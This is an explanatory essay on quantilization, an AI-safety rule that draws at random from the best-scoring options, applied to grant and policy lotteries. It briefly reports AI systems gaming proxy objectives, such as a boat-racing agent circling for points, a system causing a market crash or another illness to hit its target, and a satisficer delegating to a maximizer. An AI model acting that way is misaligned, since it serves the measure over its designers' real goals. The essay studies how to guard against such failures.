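# Choosing Policies by Lottery Among Acceptable Proposals: Quantilization as an Institutional Rule

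## What the rule is and where it comes from

Quantilization is a rule for choosing among options when the score that ranks them may be wrong. The chooser draws an option at random from the top-scoring fraction instead of taking the one with the highest score. Jessica Taylor, a researcher in AI safety, proposed the rule in 2015 for artificial agents. Several research funders have separately adopted something similar, drawing lots among the grant proposals that pass peer review. A small invented example makes it easier to discuss whether such a draw can keep an institution away from the proposals that its measure gets most wrong.

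Suppose a city must adopt one of 100 proposals, and its analysts forecast the benefit of each in a common unit. The highest forecast is 20, the ten highest average 15, and all 100 average 5. The city sees only these forecasts, so it doesn't know that two of the proposals would also do 50 units of harm. Both are among the ten with the highest forecasts, and one of them ranks first.

The forecast here is a *proxy score*, a number that an institution uses to rank proposals and that stands in for what it cares about. A panel's rating of a grant application is another example. *Hidden harm* is the amount by which a proposal's true value falls short of its proxy score, so the proposal in first place, with a score of 20 and a hidden harm of 50, has a true value of minus 30. The other 98 have no hidden harm. The *base distribution* is the distribution of options before anyone selects by score. For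 the city, it is the 100 proposals as they came in, each counting equally. If the city draws lots, it needs a *quality bar*, the score or judgment that a proposal must meet to enter the draw. The bar can be a fixed level, such as a forecast of at least 12, or a fixed share, such as the best tenth. The proposals that clear it form the *eligible pool*. If the city instead adopts the proposal with the highest score, it follows *top-ranked choice*.

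Two bad proposals out of 100 could land in the top ten by chance, or because the forecast misses what is wrong with them. For example, a plan that saves money by putting off repairs will score well because the forecast leaves the repairs out.

### Goodhart's law

A measure tends to stop tracking its goal once people optimize their decisions for the measure. This is usually called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy that a regularity in past data will "tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) starts from the broader popular wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

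Several different things can go wrong under that one name. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, separate four of them.

The *regressional* form affects every imperfect measure. The score equals the true value plus some noise, so selecting for high scores selects for favorable noise as well as real value.

In the *extremal* form, very high scores come from conditions unlike those in which the score was correlated with the goal. One of Manheim and Garrabrant's examples is a wind gauge that reads too low once the wind exceeds its design limit, so the relation between the reading and the damage changes above that limit.

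The *causal* form arises when the institution changes the score, or something connected with it, and the change breaks the link between the score and the goal. For example, a teacher can raise students' grades without teaching them anything.

The *adversarial* form requires other people who have their own goals and know which measure the institution uses. In the standard, possibly legendary story, British authorities in colonial India paid a reward for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it.

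Not all of these forms call for a lottery. If the city's only problem were ordinary regressional noise, it should still adopt the top-ranked proposal and expect somewhat less than 20 from it. A draw would lower the expected value and give little protection. The shape of the error also matters. According to *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, bell-curve error produces only a very weak version of the law, whereas heavy-tailed error, which makes very large mistakes much more common, can make true value fall as scores rise near the top.

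*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) introduces quantilization in its discussion of the extremal form of Goodhart's law. It argues that typical options are mostly safe from this problem, which arises when a chooser optimizes hard enough to leave the typical range. It also warns that the proxy may show no sign of breaking down while optimization is weak. An institution that has used a score for years to weed out hopeless proposals, and found it reliable, has therefore learned little about how well the score works for picking a single winner.

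*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves that a sufficiently capable agent that maximizes a proxy will cause a catastrophe unless an astronomical amount of information about the true goal went into the proxy. Without that information, the agent would do better to ignore the proxy and keep performance at its present level. But the paper also proves, under a technical condition, that even with little information, some proxy will improve on present performance if the agent's capabilities are limited enough. A flawed measure can therefore be worth using in moderation. Quantilization moderates its use by adding chance to the choice instead of limiting what the agent can do.

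### The quantilizer

Taylor was a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the theory of safe AI, and presented the idea at a workshop of the 2016 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. According to MIRI's announcement, *New paper*, the worry behind the idea was that a system might pursue its stated goal and disregard everything the goal leaves out. For instance, it might try to make money on the stock market regardless of whether it causes a crash.

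A quantilizer ranks the options by score, keeps the best-scoring share q of the base distribution (the *selection share*), and draws one option from that share in proportion to the base distribution. If p(a) is the weight of option a in the base distribution, the quantilizer picks a with probability p(a)/q when a is in the best-scoring share, and never otherwise. For the city, each proposal has a weight of 0.01, so with a q of 0.1, the ten best proposals each have a chance of 0.01/0.1, or one in ten.

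When weights are unequal, an option can fall only partly within the share, and only that part of its weight counts. Suppose the two best options each have a weight of 0.06, and q is again 0.1. The first option's chance of being chosen is 0.06/0.1, or 0.6. Only 0.04 of the second option's weight fits within the share, so its chance is 0.04/0.1, or 0.4.

At a selection share of q = 1, the quantilizer reproduces the base distribution, and as q shrinks towards zero it approaches top-ranked choice. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) describes these two extremes as pure imitation and pure optimization, since in the AI setting the base distribution usually consists of things that people have done or would do. For any q, no option becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was in the base distribution, which limits the expected harm.

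The rule can still select the top-ranked proposal. At q = 0.1, the city adopts that proposal, along with its hidden harm, one time in ten, whereas top-ranked choice would adopt it every time. Demski and Garrabrant compare the situation to a large heap of apples with one rotten apple. Someone who takes an apple at random will very probably get a sound one without inspecting any, whereas someone who searches hard for the apple with the best score may end up choosing only among bad apples. But this comparison assumes a draw from the whole heap, and the rule draws only from the best-scoring tenth. That tenth may well contain a higher proportion of rotten apples than the whole heap, just as the city's top tenth contains a higher proportion of harmful proposals.

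The rule also depends heavily on the base distribution. In Taylor's setting, this can weight actions by how likely a human is to take them, so bizarre actions get almost no weight. MIRI gives the example of an AI system that must reduce cancer rates and could do so by increasing some other fatal illness. A quantilizer will rarely draw that plan, however well it scores, because people hardly ever act that way. An institution's base distribution, by contrast, is the set of proposals it receives, so a reckless proposal among 100 has the same one-in-100 weight as a sensible one. Demski and Garrabrant describe the base distribution as a "trusted" one, in which the average error is known to be small, and ask where such distributions come from. A city or a funder could only answer that its usual proposals are tolerably safe, and it would have to check that they are.

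Carey calls quantilization the first formal proposal against specification gaming, AI researchers' term for behaviour that scores well on the stated objective but badly in the designer's judgment. In a well-known case, a game-playing program that was meant to race a boat circled endlessly to collect points. Carey also notes that Mishra, Abbeel and Mordatch independently developed the same method in 2017, as a way for a machine to plan with an imperfect model of its surroundings. LessWrong's wiki entry *Quantilization*, however, describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a design that anyone could build. One difficulty is that an AI system may face too many possible actions to sample and score properly. A city with 100 forecasts on a spreadsheet avoids this problem because it can sort the column and draw a number at random.

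### How it differs from satisficing

Herbert Simon introduced *satisficing* in 1955. *Satisficing*, a survey in the *Journal of Economic Literature*, describes an agent that searches for an alternative that meets an aspiration level instead of optimizing. The AI safety institute MIRI presents quantilization as a way to formalize this idea.

Quantilization, the formal version of satisficing, fixes the probability of choosing each option, which limits the chance of picking the one whose score is most inaccurate. Satisficing sets no such limit. It allows any option that is good enough, and the highest-scoring option always qualifies if any does. A city whose only rule is to adopt some proposal with a forecast of at least 12 could adopt the top-ranked proposal every time without breaking the rule.

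A satisficing AI system might build a maximizer and hand the job over to it, since maximizing is a very effective way to clear a threshold. MIRI replies that maximizing need not be an effective way to quantilize, because a quantilizer will seldom delegate in this way if its base distribution gives such delegation little weight. Institutions can face a similar problem. A city that asks only for a passing forecast may hire a consultant who delivers the plan with the highest forecast they can obtain.

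Satisficing is nearly the same as quantilization if the city reads the proposals in random order and adopts the first that reaches 12. Every proposal at or above 12 is then equally likely to be adopted, so the city has in effect held a lottery among them. This isn't true if the city reads the proposals in the order they arrived or the order in which their backers telephoned.

### Two kinds of lottery

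Funders that draw lots have mostly used one of two procedures. *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* (Goldberg, Fanti and Shah, 2025) presents both as algorithms.

The more common version is a *uniform draw above a bar*. The funder sets a quality bar, rejects the proposals below it and gives all the others the same chance of being funded.

The *three-tier lottery* is more elaborate. In the version that the Swiss National Science Foundation developed, the funder estimates the quality of each proposal and puts an interval around the estimate to show how uncertain it is. If it has money for k proposals, it takes the k-th highest estimate as a provisional funding line. It funds proposals whose whole interval lies above the line, rejects those whose whole interval lies below it, and allocates the remaining money by lottery among those whose interval contains the line.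 Other funders get the same three tiers without statistics by having the panel sort proposals into outstanding, fundable and not fundable.

Suppose the city had money for five proposals instead of one. In a uniform draw, the ten best proposals form the eligible pool. In a three-tier lottery, the intervals of the first two proposals lie entirely above the line, and those of the third through eighth contain it. The chances of adoption then differ as follows.

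| Rank by proxy score | Top-ranked choice | Uniform draw above a bar | Three-tier lottery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| 3–5 | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| 6–8 | 0% | 50% | 50% |
| 9–10 | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| 11–100 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

If the city drew its five proposals from all 100, each would have a 5% chance of selection. The uniform draw raises that to 50% for the ten best, a factor of ten, which equals 1/q for a selection share q of 0.1. It behaves like a quantilizer that fills five places instead of one. The three-tier lottery raises the chance to 100% for the top two proposals, a factor of 20, as does top-ranked choice. Both rules therefore always select the first-place proposal, which has a hidden harm of 50.

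(With a single place to fill, the interval version loses its top tier, because no proposal's interval can lie wholly above the highest estimate. It then becomes a uniform draw among the proposals whose intervals contain the leader's score. A panel that can declare one proposal outstanding keeps its top tier even then.)

The uniform draw also differs from a quantilizer when the bar is a fixed level, because the selection share q then depends on how many proposals clear it. If 30 of the 100 do, q is 0.3. If two do, q is 0.02 and the city chooses between the top two with equal odds. If only one does, the city selects the top-ranked proposal, as it would without a lottery. A funder that wants steady protection has to fix the share and let the level vary, so in a poor year it will draw from proposals it does not much like.

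Goldberg and colleagues object that a uniform draw can fund a weaker proposal over a clearly stronger one. This is a real drawback when the top scores are sound. The three-tier lottery avoids it by using the draw only for proposals whose scores are not clearly separated from the funding line. However, its intervals reflect only the sources of uncertainty used to calculate them, such as disagreement among reviewers. When every reviewer overlooks the same harm, they agree on a high score, the interval is narrow, and the proposal is funded without a draw.

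## How much protection a random draw guarantees

A quantilizer caps each option's chance of selection, which limits expected harm even when no reviewer has noticed the harm. The institution must know that the average harm across the base distribution is small, but it needn't know which options are harmful.

### The bound and its proof

Let U(a) be the proxy score of option a and V(a) its true value, so that its hidden harm is h(a) = U(a) − V(a). As before, p(a) is the option's weight in the base distribution and q is the selection share. Write Q(a) for the probability that the quantilizer picks option a. This is p(a)/q for an option wholly within the best-scoring share, less for one that falls partly outside it, and zero for the rest. The same cap therefore holds for every option, as Carey proves in a lemma:

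Q(a) ≤ p(a)/q

Now suppose that hidden harm is never negative, meaning that no option is worth more than its score, and that it averages k over the base distribution. The expected hidden harm after the draw is the sum of Q(a)h(a) over all options. Since no h(a) is negative, replacing each Q(a) with p(a)/q can't make the sum smaller:

Σ Q(a)h(a) ≤ Σ p(a)h(a)/q = k/q

A draw from the best tenth has at most ten times the expected harm of a draw from all proposals, and a draw from the best hundredth has at most a hundred times. The expected true value is at least the average score of the selected share minus k/q. Demski and Garrabrant explain this limit with the worst case, in which all the overestimation lies in the share the quantilizer draws from.

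The city's proposals are an instance of that worst case. Two of the 100 do 50 units of harm each, so k is 1, and a draw from the top ten has an expected harm of at most 1/0.1, or 10. Both harmful proposals are in the top ten, so the actual figure is 0.2 × 50, which is also 10. The three rules compare as follows:

- Top-ranked choice gives 20 − 50 = −30.
- A draw from the top ten gives 15 − 10 = +5 on average.
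- A draw from all 100 gives 5 − 1 = +4 on average.

Nearly all of the improvement comes from no longer taking the top proposal every time, since a city that ignored the forecasts and drew from the whole pile would expect only one unit less. The +5 is an average over many hypothetical draws. In any single draw, the city has an 80% chance of picking a harmless proposal and a 20% chance of picking one that does 50 units of harm.

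### Choosing the share

A real city wouldn't know where the harm lies. At best it would know k, and could then work out what each selection share guarantees. Suppose the proposals ranked 11 to 20 have an average forecast of 9, and those ranked 21 to 50 an average of 5.

| Draw from | q | Average score | Expected harm at most | Guaranteed expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top proposal only | 0.01 | 20 | 100 | −80 |
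| Top 10 | 0.1 | 15 | 10 | +5 |
| Top 20 | 0.2 | 12 | 5 | +7 |
| Top 50 | 0.5 | 7.8 | 2 | +5.8 |
| All 100 | 1 | 5 | 1 | +4 |

The figure for the top proposal is −80 instead of −30 because a city that knows only the average can't rule out that one proposal causes all 100 units of harm.

With these numbers, drawing from the top twenty gives the best guarantee, but with other scores the best share could be different. If all the forecasts were about equal, narrowing the draw would add risk for almost no gain, so the city should draw from all the proposals. If k were zero, it should adopt the top proposal.

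Demski and Garrabrant suggest that the institution first decide how much expected harm r it will accept, then set q = k/r. A city that accepts 5 units would draw from the top 20%. They also consider this approach dangerous, because raising r seems to improve performance until the system fails, possibly without warning. If the city narrows its draw from the top twenty proposals to the top ten, the average forecast rises from 12 to 15, but the limit on expected harm also doubles from 5 to 10, which the forecasts don't show.

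A narrow draw also magnifies any mistake about k. If the true average harm is 2 instead of 1, the guarantee for a draw from the top ten falls from +5 to −5, while the guarantee for a draw from all 100 falls only from +4 to +3.

### Why no other rule guarantees more

Taylor also proved that the quantilizer has the highest expected score of any rule that keeps expected harm within 1/q times that of the base distribution, no matter which proposals are harmful.

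If a rule picks some option a with probability above p(a)/q, and that option accounts for all the harm, the expected harm exceeds k/q. A rule that keeps expected harm within k/q for every possible pattern of harm must therefore cap each option's probability at p(a)/q. The quantilizer gets the highest score under these caps by giving the best option as much probability as its cap allows, then the next best, and so on until no probability is left.

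The theorem rules out some compromises that look cautious. Suppose the city tosses a coin, adopting the top-ranked proposal on heads and drawing at random from all 100 on tails. The average score is 12.5, but the top proposal has a 50.5% chance of adoption, which is 50.5 times its 1% chance in a draw from all 100. Expected harm could therefore reach 50.5, so the guarantee is −38. A draw from the top twenty has nearly the same average score, 12, and guarantees +7.

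Carey makes a similar point about AI methods that combine a score with a penalty for straying from what people normally do. If such a method then picks the option with the best total, it chooses that option with probability 1, and the potential loss has no limit when the number of possible actions is very large. A city that marks down risky-looking proposals and then adopts the winner has the same weakness on a smaller scale. The markdown may help if the city spots the harm, but the winner's chance of adoption has still risen from 1% to 100%.

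This guarantee is for the worst pattern of harm. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, point out that randomizing would achieve nothing if the errors fell on options at random. In the city's case, if two harmful proposals were placed at random among the 100, every proposal would have an expected harm of 1. Choosing the top-ranked proposal would then be worth 20 − 1 = 19 and drawing from the top ten only 15 − 1 = 14, so the lottery would lose the city 5 units without reducing expected harm. In Everitt and colleagues' motivating examples, the agent prefers exactly the options with false scores. A draw is worthwhile only if harm is concentrated near the top of the ranking like this, as it can be when errors are heavy-tailed.

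### When scores can also be too low

So far we have assumed that no proposal is worth more than its score, but real forecasts err in both directions. Carey works out the guarantee for this case, with k as a net average, so proposals that turn out better than their scores offset those that turn out worse.

Suppose first that true value can fall short of the score by any amount but can exceed it by at most c. The best guarantee then still comes from a quantilizer, and it equals

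average score of the selected share − k/q − (1 − q)c/q

The last term can be very large. If proposals can be worth up to 5 units more than their forecasts, the top-ten draw loses another 0.9 × 5/0.1, or 45 units, and its guarantee drops from +5 to −40. The 90 proposals outside the top ten could have 450 units of unforeseen benefit among them, so the top ten could have 550 units of unforeseen harm, or 55 each, while the net harm in the pool stayed at 100. A draw from all 100 proposals keeps its guarantee of +4, because the gains and losses cancel across the whole pool. The top-ten draw has the worse guarantee once c exceeds about 0.11.

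An institution can avoid this problem by counting only shortfalls in the average k. If every proposal that met or beat its forecast counts as zero harm, the original proof works again and the limit is k/q, however far some proposals exceed their forecasts. Demski and Garrabrant's condition, a small average error under the base distribution, has the same effect as long as errors in opposite directions don't cancel. A finance ministry therefore can't get this guarantee just by checking that its forecasts are right on average. If half its forecasts are 50 too high and half are 50 too low, they are right on average, but the best-scoring tenth could consist entirely of overestimates.

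Carey's results are different when losses have a limit and gains have none. If no proposal can fall short of its score by more than c, top-ranked choice guarantees the highest score minus c. Imitation, the draw from the whole base distribution, guarantees the average score minus k. Carey proves that no rule has a better guarantee than the better of these two, so a draw from the top share is never the best choice. If c were 10, top-ranked choice would guarantee the city 20 − 10 = 10, the top-ten draw would guarantee 15 − 10 = 5, and a draw from all 100 would guarantee 4. If c were 50, top-ranked choice would guarantee only −30, and the city should draw from all 100.

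When errors have no limit in either direction, only imitation has any guarantee. Every other rule makes some option more likely than it was in the base distribution and another less likely. In the worst case, the more likely option has an enormous hidden loss and the less likely one an enormous hidden gain, while the net average stays the same. This result concerns only guarantees. In Carey's own experiments, quantilizers did better than maximizers even where no guarantee applied.

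### Which case fits public policy

A failed research project usually loses only the funder's money and several years of some people's work, whereas a breakthrough can be worth far more than any panel predicted. In this situation, Carey's theorems support either choosing the top-ranked proposal or drawing from all proposals. The usual argument for quantilizing is therefore weak for most research funding, and a funder that draws lots needs some other reason, such as saving reviewers' time or treating similar applicants alike. Research that could produce a dangerous pathogen is an exception, since one project could do harm far beyond its budget.

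Laws and public works are closer to the case that suits a quantilizer. A badly designed dam or banking reform can do many times more damage than its forecast benefit. Some policies also do much better than forecast, but large pleasant surprises may be less common, because the people who draft a proposal want it to succeed. They have probably counted every benefit they could think of, and they have less reason to look hard for the costs. If so, shortfalls are the main danger, and an institution that records them separately can use the k/q limit. This assumption depends on the institution, and it would be less plausible where cautious civil servants make the forecasts.

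MIRI, citing Taylor's paper, also reports that quantilizers do badly when ordinary options tend to be either very good or very bad. Suppose that half of the city's 100 proposals will turn out 40 units worse than forecast and the other half 40 units better. A draw from all 100 has an expected value of 5, because the errors cancel. A draw from the top ten could have an expected value of 15 − 40 = −25, if all ten are overestimates. Choosing the top-ranked proposal could do no worse than 20 − 40 = −20. The draw from the top ten therefore has the worst guarantee of the three here. Decisions about war or a new constitution may be of this kind.

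### What an institution must know about its proposals

For an institution that gives every proposal the same weight, the limit has a simpler form. If it receives N proposals and m of them clear the quality bar, then q is m/N. The average harm k is the total harm divided by N. Dividing one by the other removes N:

k/q = total hidden harm in the pool ÷ number of eligible proposals

If the pool contains 100 units of harm in total and the bar is fixed, the city's expected harm from a random draw is at most about 3.3 units when thirty proposals clear the bar, 10 when ten do, and 50 when only two do.

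The formula also shows what doesn't help. If 100 hopeless but harmless proposals arrive along with the original 100, a fixed bar keeps them all out, and the limit stays where it was. A fixed share of one tenth would now admit twenty proposals instead of ten and lower the limit to 5. But the ten additional places go to proposals with lower scores, so the city pays for the extra protection in forecast benefit. (People who submit proposals can of course change the pool on purpose.)

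Everitt and colleagues analyze a draw with a fixed bar and count the bad options instead of averaging the harm. Their agent picks with equal probability among all states whose observed reward reaches a threshold. They assume that at most b states have a false reward. In the worst case, all b are eligible and worth nothing, and the other eligible states are worth exactly the threshold. With m eligible states, the expected true reward is therefore at least (1 − b/m) times the threshold. For a city with a bar of 12 and at most two bad proposals among ten eligible ones, this gives 0.8 × 12, or 9.6. That figure is too optimistic for the running example, where the bad proposals have negative value. Still, a count may be easier to defend than an average, because an auditor might be willing to say that no more than two proposals in a typical year are seriously defective, but unwilling to estimate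 the harm.

Either way, somebody has to estimate how much harm the pool contains. Demski and Garrabrant leave open how to do this, and it is hard when harm is rare. If 2% of proposals are harmful, a random sample of 20 will contain no harmful ones about two times in three. To get such a sample, the institution must also adopt 20 proposals at random and wait for the results. Records of past decisions are easier to get, but they mostly cover proposals that ranked near the top. Harm may be much more common among those than in the whole pool, as it is for the city.

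Which error statistic the institution keeps also matters. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, study a common way of improving a language model's answers, in which the model drafts N answers, an imperfect second model scores them, and the highest-scoring one is selected. They measure the score's accuracy by its average squared error under the base distribution. They prove that selecting the top answer eventually gives worse results as N grows. They also prove that, for any selection method, the rarer good answers are in the base distribution, the more a given scoring error can lower the quality of the selected answer.

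The average squared error, s, gives a second limit on the lottery's harm. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the expected harm of a draw from the best-scoring share q is at most the square root of s/q. For the city, s is 2 × 2,500/100, or 50. The limit for the top-ten draw is then about 22, which is weaker than the limit of 10 from the average harm. For top-ranked choice, however, the limit is about 71, compared with 100 from the average harm. Squaring weights large errors heavily, so a small s rules out all the harm being in one proposal. An institution that keeps both statistics can use whichever limit is lower.

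### Repeated draws

The k/q limit applies to the expected harm of each decision, so the risk accumulates when an institution holds repeated lotteries. Suppose the city holds one every year for five years, with a new pool each time, and two of the ten eligible proposals are harmful each year. The chance of avoiding harm in all five draws is 0.8⁵, or about 33%, so the city has a 67% chance of adopting at least one harmful proposal. Choosing the top-ranked proposal would be worse if a harmful one ranked first every year, because the city would adopt all five. A draw from all 100 proposals would carry a 2% risk each year and about a 10% risk over five years.

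The same problem arises when a funder draws several proposals at once. If it draws five of the ten eligible proposals, it has a 78% chance of including at least one of the two harmful ones.

How much this matters depends on whether the institution can recover. If the city can repair the damage, it should care about the total harm. Five draws with an expected harm of 10 each have an expected total of 50, so the guarantee still holds: this is at most ten times the expected harm of five draws from the whole pool. If a single harmful proposal would bankrupt the city, it should care about the 67% risk over five years. To keep that risk at 10%, it would need a yearly risk of about 2%, which is the rate in the whole pool, so it could not use its forecasts at all.

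Harm can also come from a combination of decisions that are safe separately. Suppose a roads department and a ferry department each draw from the best ten of their own 100 proposals. One road proposal closes a bridge for repairs, and one ferry proposal ends the only other crossing. Of the 10,000 possible pairs of proposals, the two draws always produce one of the 100 in which both proposals are in the top ten. Each of those pairs is 100 times as likely as it would be if each department drew from all its proposals, so the limit on this kind of harm is k/q² instead of k/q. With five departments, each combination of top-ten proposals would be 100,000 times as likely. MIRI lists repeated games among the situations in which Taylor found that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly.

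The city could restore the factor of ten by treating the pair as one decision, scoring all 10,000 pairs and drawing from the best 1,000. The average score would fall because some of those pairs include a mediocre proposal, and the departments would have to agree to a joint draw. With five departments there would be ten billion combinations, and nobody could review more than a tiny fraction of them for conflicts.

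### Whether a quantilizer is only a weaker optimizer

One objection to quantilizers is that they are ordinary optimizers with a short search. Someone reading proposals at random needs to read about 1/q proposals, on average, to find one from the best-scoring share q. Specifying which of 1/q proposals to take requires log₂(1/q) bits, or about 3.3 bits when q is 0.1. An optimizer limited to 3.3 bits would therefore score about as well as a 0.1-quantilizer. For comparison, picking the top proposal out of 100 takes 6.6 bits. If a strongly limited optimizer isn't safe enough, the objection goes, then a quantilizer isn't either.

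Adam Jermyn (2022), in *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, draws a similar conclusion about AI systems that imitate human text. A quantilizer gains only log(1/q) bits over sampling from the imitator, and it must generate about 1/q samples to do so. Jermyn argues that a quantilizer is more dangerous than the imitator to the extent that it is more powerful, because it more often selects outputs that the imitator would rarely produce.

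The arithmetic is right, but a bit count measures only how selective the search is, and the danger also depends on what the search could find. A reply to Jermyn's post argues that quantilizers were meant to be safer than systems with no trusted base distribution, when the base distribution is in fact safe and the task requires little filtering. On this view, the main risk is that the base distribution is unsafe. Three bits of search through 100 proposals from experienced engineers will probably find a decent bridge. Finding one among randomly generated drawings would take an enormous number of bits, which would make the k/q limit too high to be useful.

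Jermyn doubts that useful limits on hidden cost exist, and the doubt is serious for an AI system that could take almost any action. A city can at least consult the results of its earlier projects. It also already does most of the work of searching, because its analysts forecast every proposal whether or not the city draws lots.

Like a limited optimizer, the city could instead draw ten of the 100 proposals at random and adopt the one with the highest forecast. A proposal can win only if it is among the ten drawn, so each has at most a one-in-ten chance of winning, and the expected harm is again at most 10. Analysts would need to forecast only those ten proposals instead of all 100.

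## When the highest score marks the worst choice

The k/q limit covers the worst pattern of harm that an institution could face. Under the pattern it actually faces, a draw may or may not help, depending on how expected true value changes near the top of the ranking. If true value keeps rising with the score, a draw loses value compared with choosing the top-scoring proposal. If it levels off, the draw loses nothing, and if it falls, the draw gains value.

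To see when each of these happens, write each score as

score = true value + error

The error is the hidden harm, and it can be negative.

### Bell-curve errors

Suppose that true values and errors are independent, follow bell curves with the same spread, and that the errors average zero. Then, in expectation, half of any forecast's distance from the average reflects true value and the other half is error. The city's average forecast is 5 and its top forecast is 20, so the top proposal has an expected true value of 5 + 7.5, or 12.5. The ten best proposals have an average forecast of 15 and an expected true value of 10. The forecast overrates the top proposal more than any other, but that proposal still has the highest expected true value, and drawing from the top ten instead lowers the expected value by 2.5 units.

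Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove a general version of this. They consider the average true value of everything that scores above a bar, which is also the expected true value of a uniform draw from that set. If true value has no upper limit, and errors are independent of it and have a light enough tail, this average grows without limit as the bar rises. Under these conditions, raising the bar eventually improves the expected result, and choosing the top-ranked option amounts to setting the strictest bar.

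This happens because bell curves thin out very fast. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* points out that fewer than 1% of the cases at least four standard deviations above the average are at least five above it. A very high score is therefore far more likely to come from a fairly large error and a fairly high true value together than from one enormous error.

### Heavy-tailed errors

When scoring errors are heavy-tailed, an extreme score usually comes from one enormous error rather than from a fairly good proposal combined with a moderate error in its favor.

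*When More Selection Is Worse* (Denrell, Liu and Le Mens, 2017) uses a simple model that makes this easy to calculate. Half the candidates are skilled, with a true value of 1, and half are unskilled, with a true value of 0. Each candidate's performance is skill plus luck. Luck follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 in one version of the model, and a t-distribution with one degree of freedom in the other. The t-distribution looks much like a bell curve in the middle but has very heavy tails. About one draw in 32 from it exceeds 10, which would practically never happen under the bell curve.

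If an institution keeps only the best-performing share of candidates, the percentage of skilled ones among them is as follows.

| Selection share | Skilled, bell-curve luck | Skilled, heavy-tailed luck |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50% | 50% |
| 40% | 73% | 67% |
| 20% | 82% | 63% |
| 7% | 89% | 55% |
| 1% | 95% | 51% |

Under the bell curve, the institution should be as selective as it can. Under the heavy tail, it does best by keeping a little under 40% of candidates, and narrowing the field to 1% loses nearly all the benefit of selecting on performance. Candidates who perform at about 1.6 are the most likely to be skilled, at 72%, compared with only 52% of those who perform at 30.

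Denrell and colleagues prove that the percentage returns to 50% exactly when luck has a "long" tail. With such a tail, if luck exceeds some very large number, it almost certainly exceeds that number plus one, so the extra unit that skill contributes makes almost no difference to anyone's chance of an extreme result. Kwa and colleagues prove the corresponding result for true values that vary continuously. If the error's tail is sufficiently heavier than the true value's, the average true value of the options scoring above a bar falls back to the average of all options as the bar rises.

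*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* examines cases between these two, using several shapes of error and mostly assuming that true values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. With exponential errors, whose tail is heavier than a bell curve's but still not classed as heavy, true value rises at first and then stays level however selective the institution becomes. With power-law errors, true value rises, then drops sharply and returns to its starting level.

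The paper also gives a rough rule for how selective an institution can be when errors have heavy tails. If ρ is the correlation between score and true value over all options, selecting a share smaller than √(1/ρ² − 1) may do more harm than good. A correlation of 0.9 would impress most people who work with panel ratings, but under this rule the institution should keep at least the best 49% of options. At 0.99 it should keep at least the best 14%, and narrowing the selection to the best 1% requires a correlation of 0.99995. But if the errors follow a bell curve, a score with a correlation of 0.99 stays informative until the institution is picking about one option in 50 billion. An institution can therefore infer little about the top options from a high correlation across the whole pool unless it also knows how the errors are distributed.

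Whether the highest score marks a good choice depends on how heavy the error's tail is relative to the tail of true value. When both follow power laws and true value has the heavier tail, *On Goodhart's law* proves that the very highest scores are an almost perfect guide to true value. Online product tests may meet this condition. According to an abstract quoted in *The inequality of A/B testing*, researchers used experiments from Microsoft's search engine Bing to measure how the true quality of proposed changes varies, and found extremely fat tails. A few changes were worth far more than the rest, so a spectacular result in a well-run test was quite likely to be real. An institution should not draw lots if its proposals differ this much in value and its scores have only modest errors.

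### Luck that lasts

The cases so far involve a single round of selection, but many institutions select repeatedly, through shortlists, renewals and promotions. It seems natural to trust whatever has survived the most rounds. Denrell and colleagues tested this by simulating 50 firms. In each period, new firms, half of them skilled, replaced the 10% with the lowest performance. Each firm's luck was set at random on entry and never changed.

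The proportion of skilled firms kept rising over 100 periods when luck followed a bell curve. When luck followed the heavy-tailed t-distribution, the proportion rose at first, then declined and ended close to 50%, so a firm that had survived 100 periods was less likely to be skilled than one that had survived 20.

Selection removes the unlucky unskilled firms early. The unskilled firms that remain have had enormous luck, so they stay above the standard as it rises. Many of the skilled firms survived with only moderate luck, because their skill helped them, so they are now just above the standard and drop out when it goes up.

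When firms drew new luck in every period, the decline disappeared and the proportion of skilled firms rose steadily, even with heavy tails. This happened because each round was a separate test, and the early rounds, when the standard was still moderate, distinguished skilled firms from unskilled ones. If a ministry uses the same forecast for screening, shortlisting and final ranking, a proposal that passes all three stages has passed only one test.

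Denrell and colleagues tested two other variations that bear on lotteries. With a fixed cutoff instead of a rising one, the proportion of skilled firms never fell, which is an argument for keeping a quality bar at the same level from round to round. In the other variation, weak performance only made a firm more likely to leave. The proportion still declined when the chance of leaving depended strongly on performance. When the dependence was weak, the proportion rose and then levelled off, but this much randomness also forced out many good firms.

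Denrell and colleagues list the conditions under which this matters. One, which is easy to check by common sense, is that an unskilled candidate could get an extreme result by luck. Someone who usually runs 100 metres in 15 seconds won't run it in under 10 on a lucky day, but a trader with no special ability can have a spectacular year. Forecasts of a policy's benefits over 30 years seem more like trading than sprinting, because a small change in one assumed growth rate can multiply the total.

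### Top performers and the second best

Denrell and Liu (2012) go further and argue that the top performers can be worse than those just below them. Liu and Tsay explain the model in *A normative theory of luck* (2023). Performance depends on merit and on how strongly early success leads to more success, as when a song gets airplay because it is already popular. If this feedback varies more from case to case than merit does, the top performers are the cases with the strongest feedback, and the second best have the highest expected merit.

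Liu and Tsay illustrate this with 8,297 acts on the American Billboard chart between 1980 and 2008. When an act reached the top 20, its next single peaked at about 40 to 45 on average. Acts that peaked between 22 and 30 had the best predicted rank for their next single. The next single is an imperfect measure of talent, and a huge hit may change an act's later career in other ways. Still, a record company that always signed the act with the biggest hit would apparently have done worse than one that signed acts from slightly lower down the chart.

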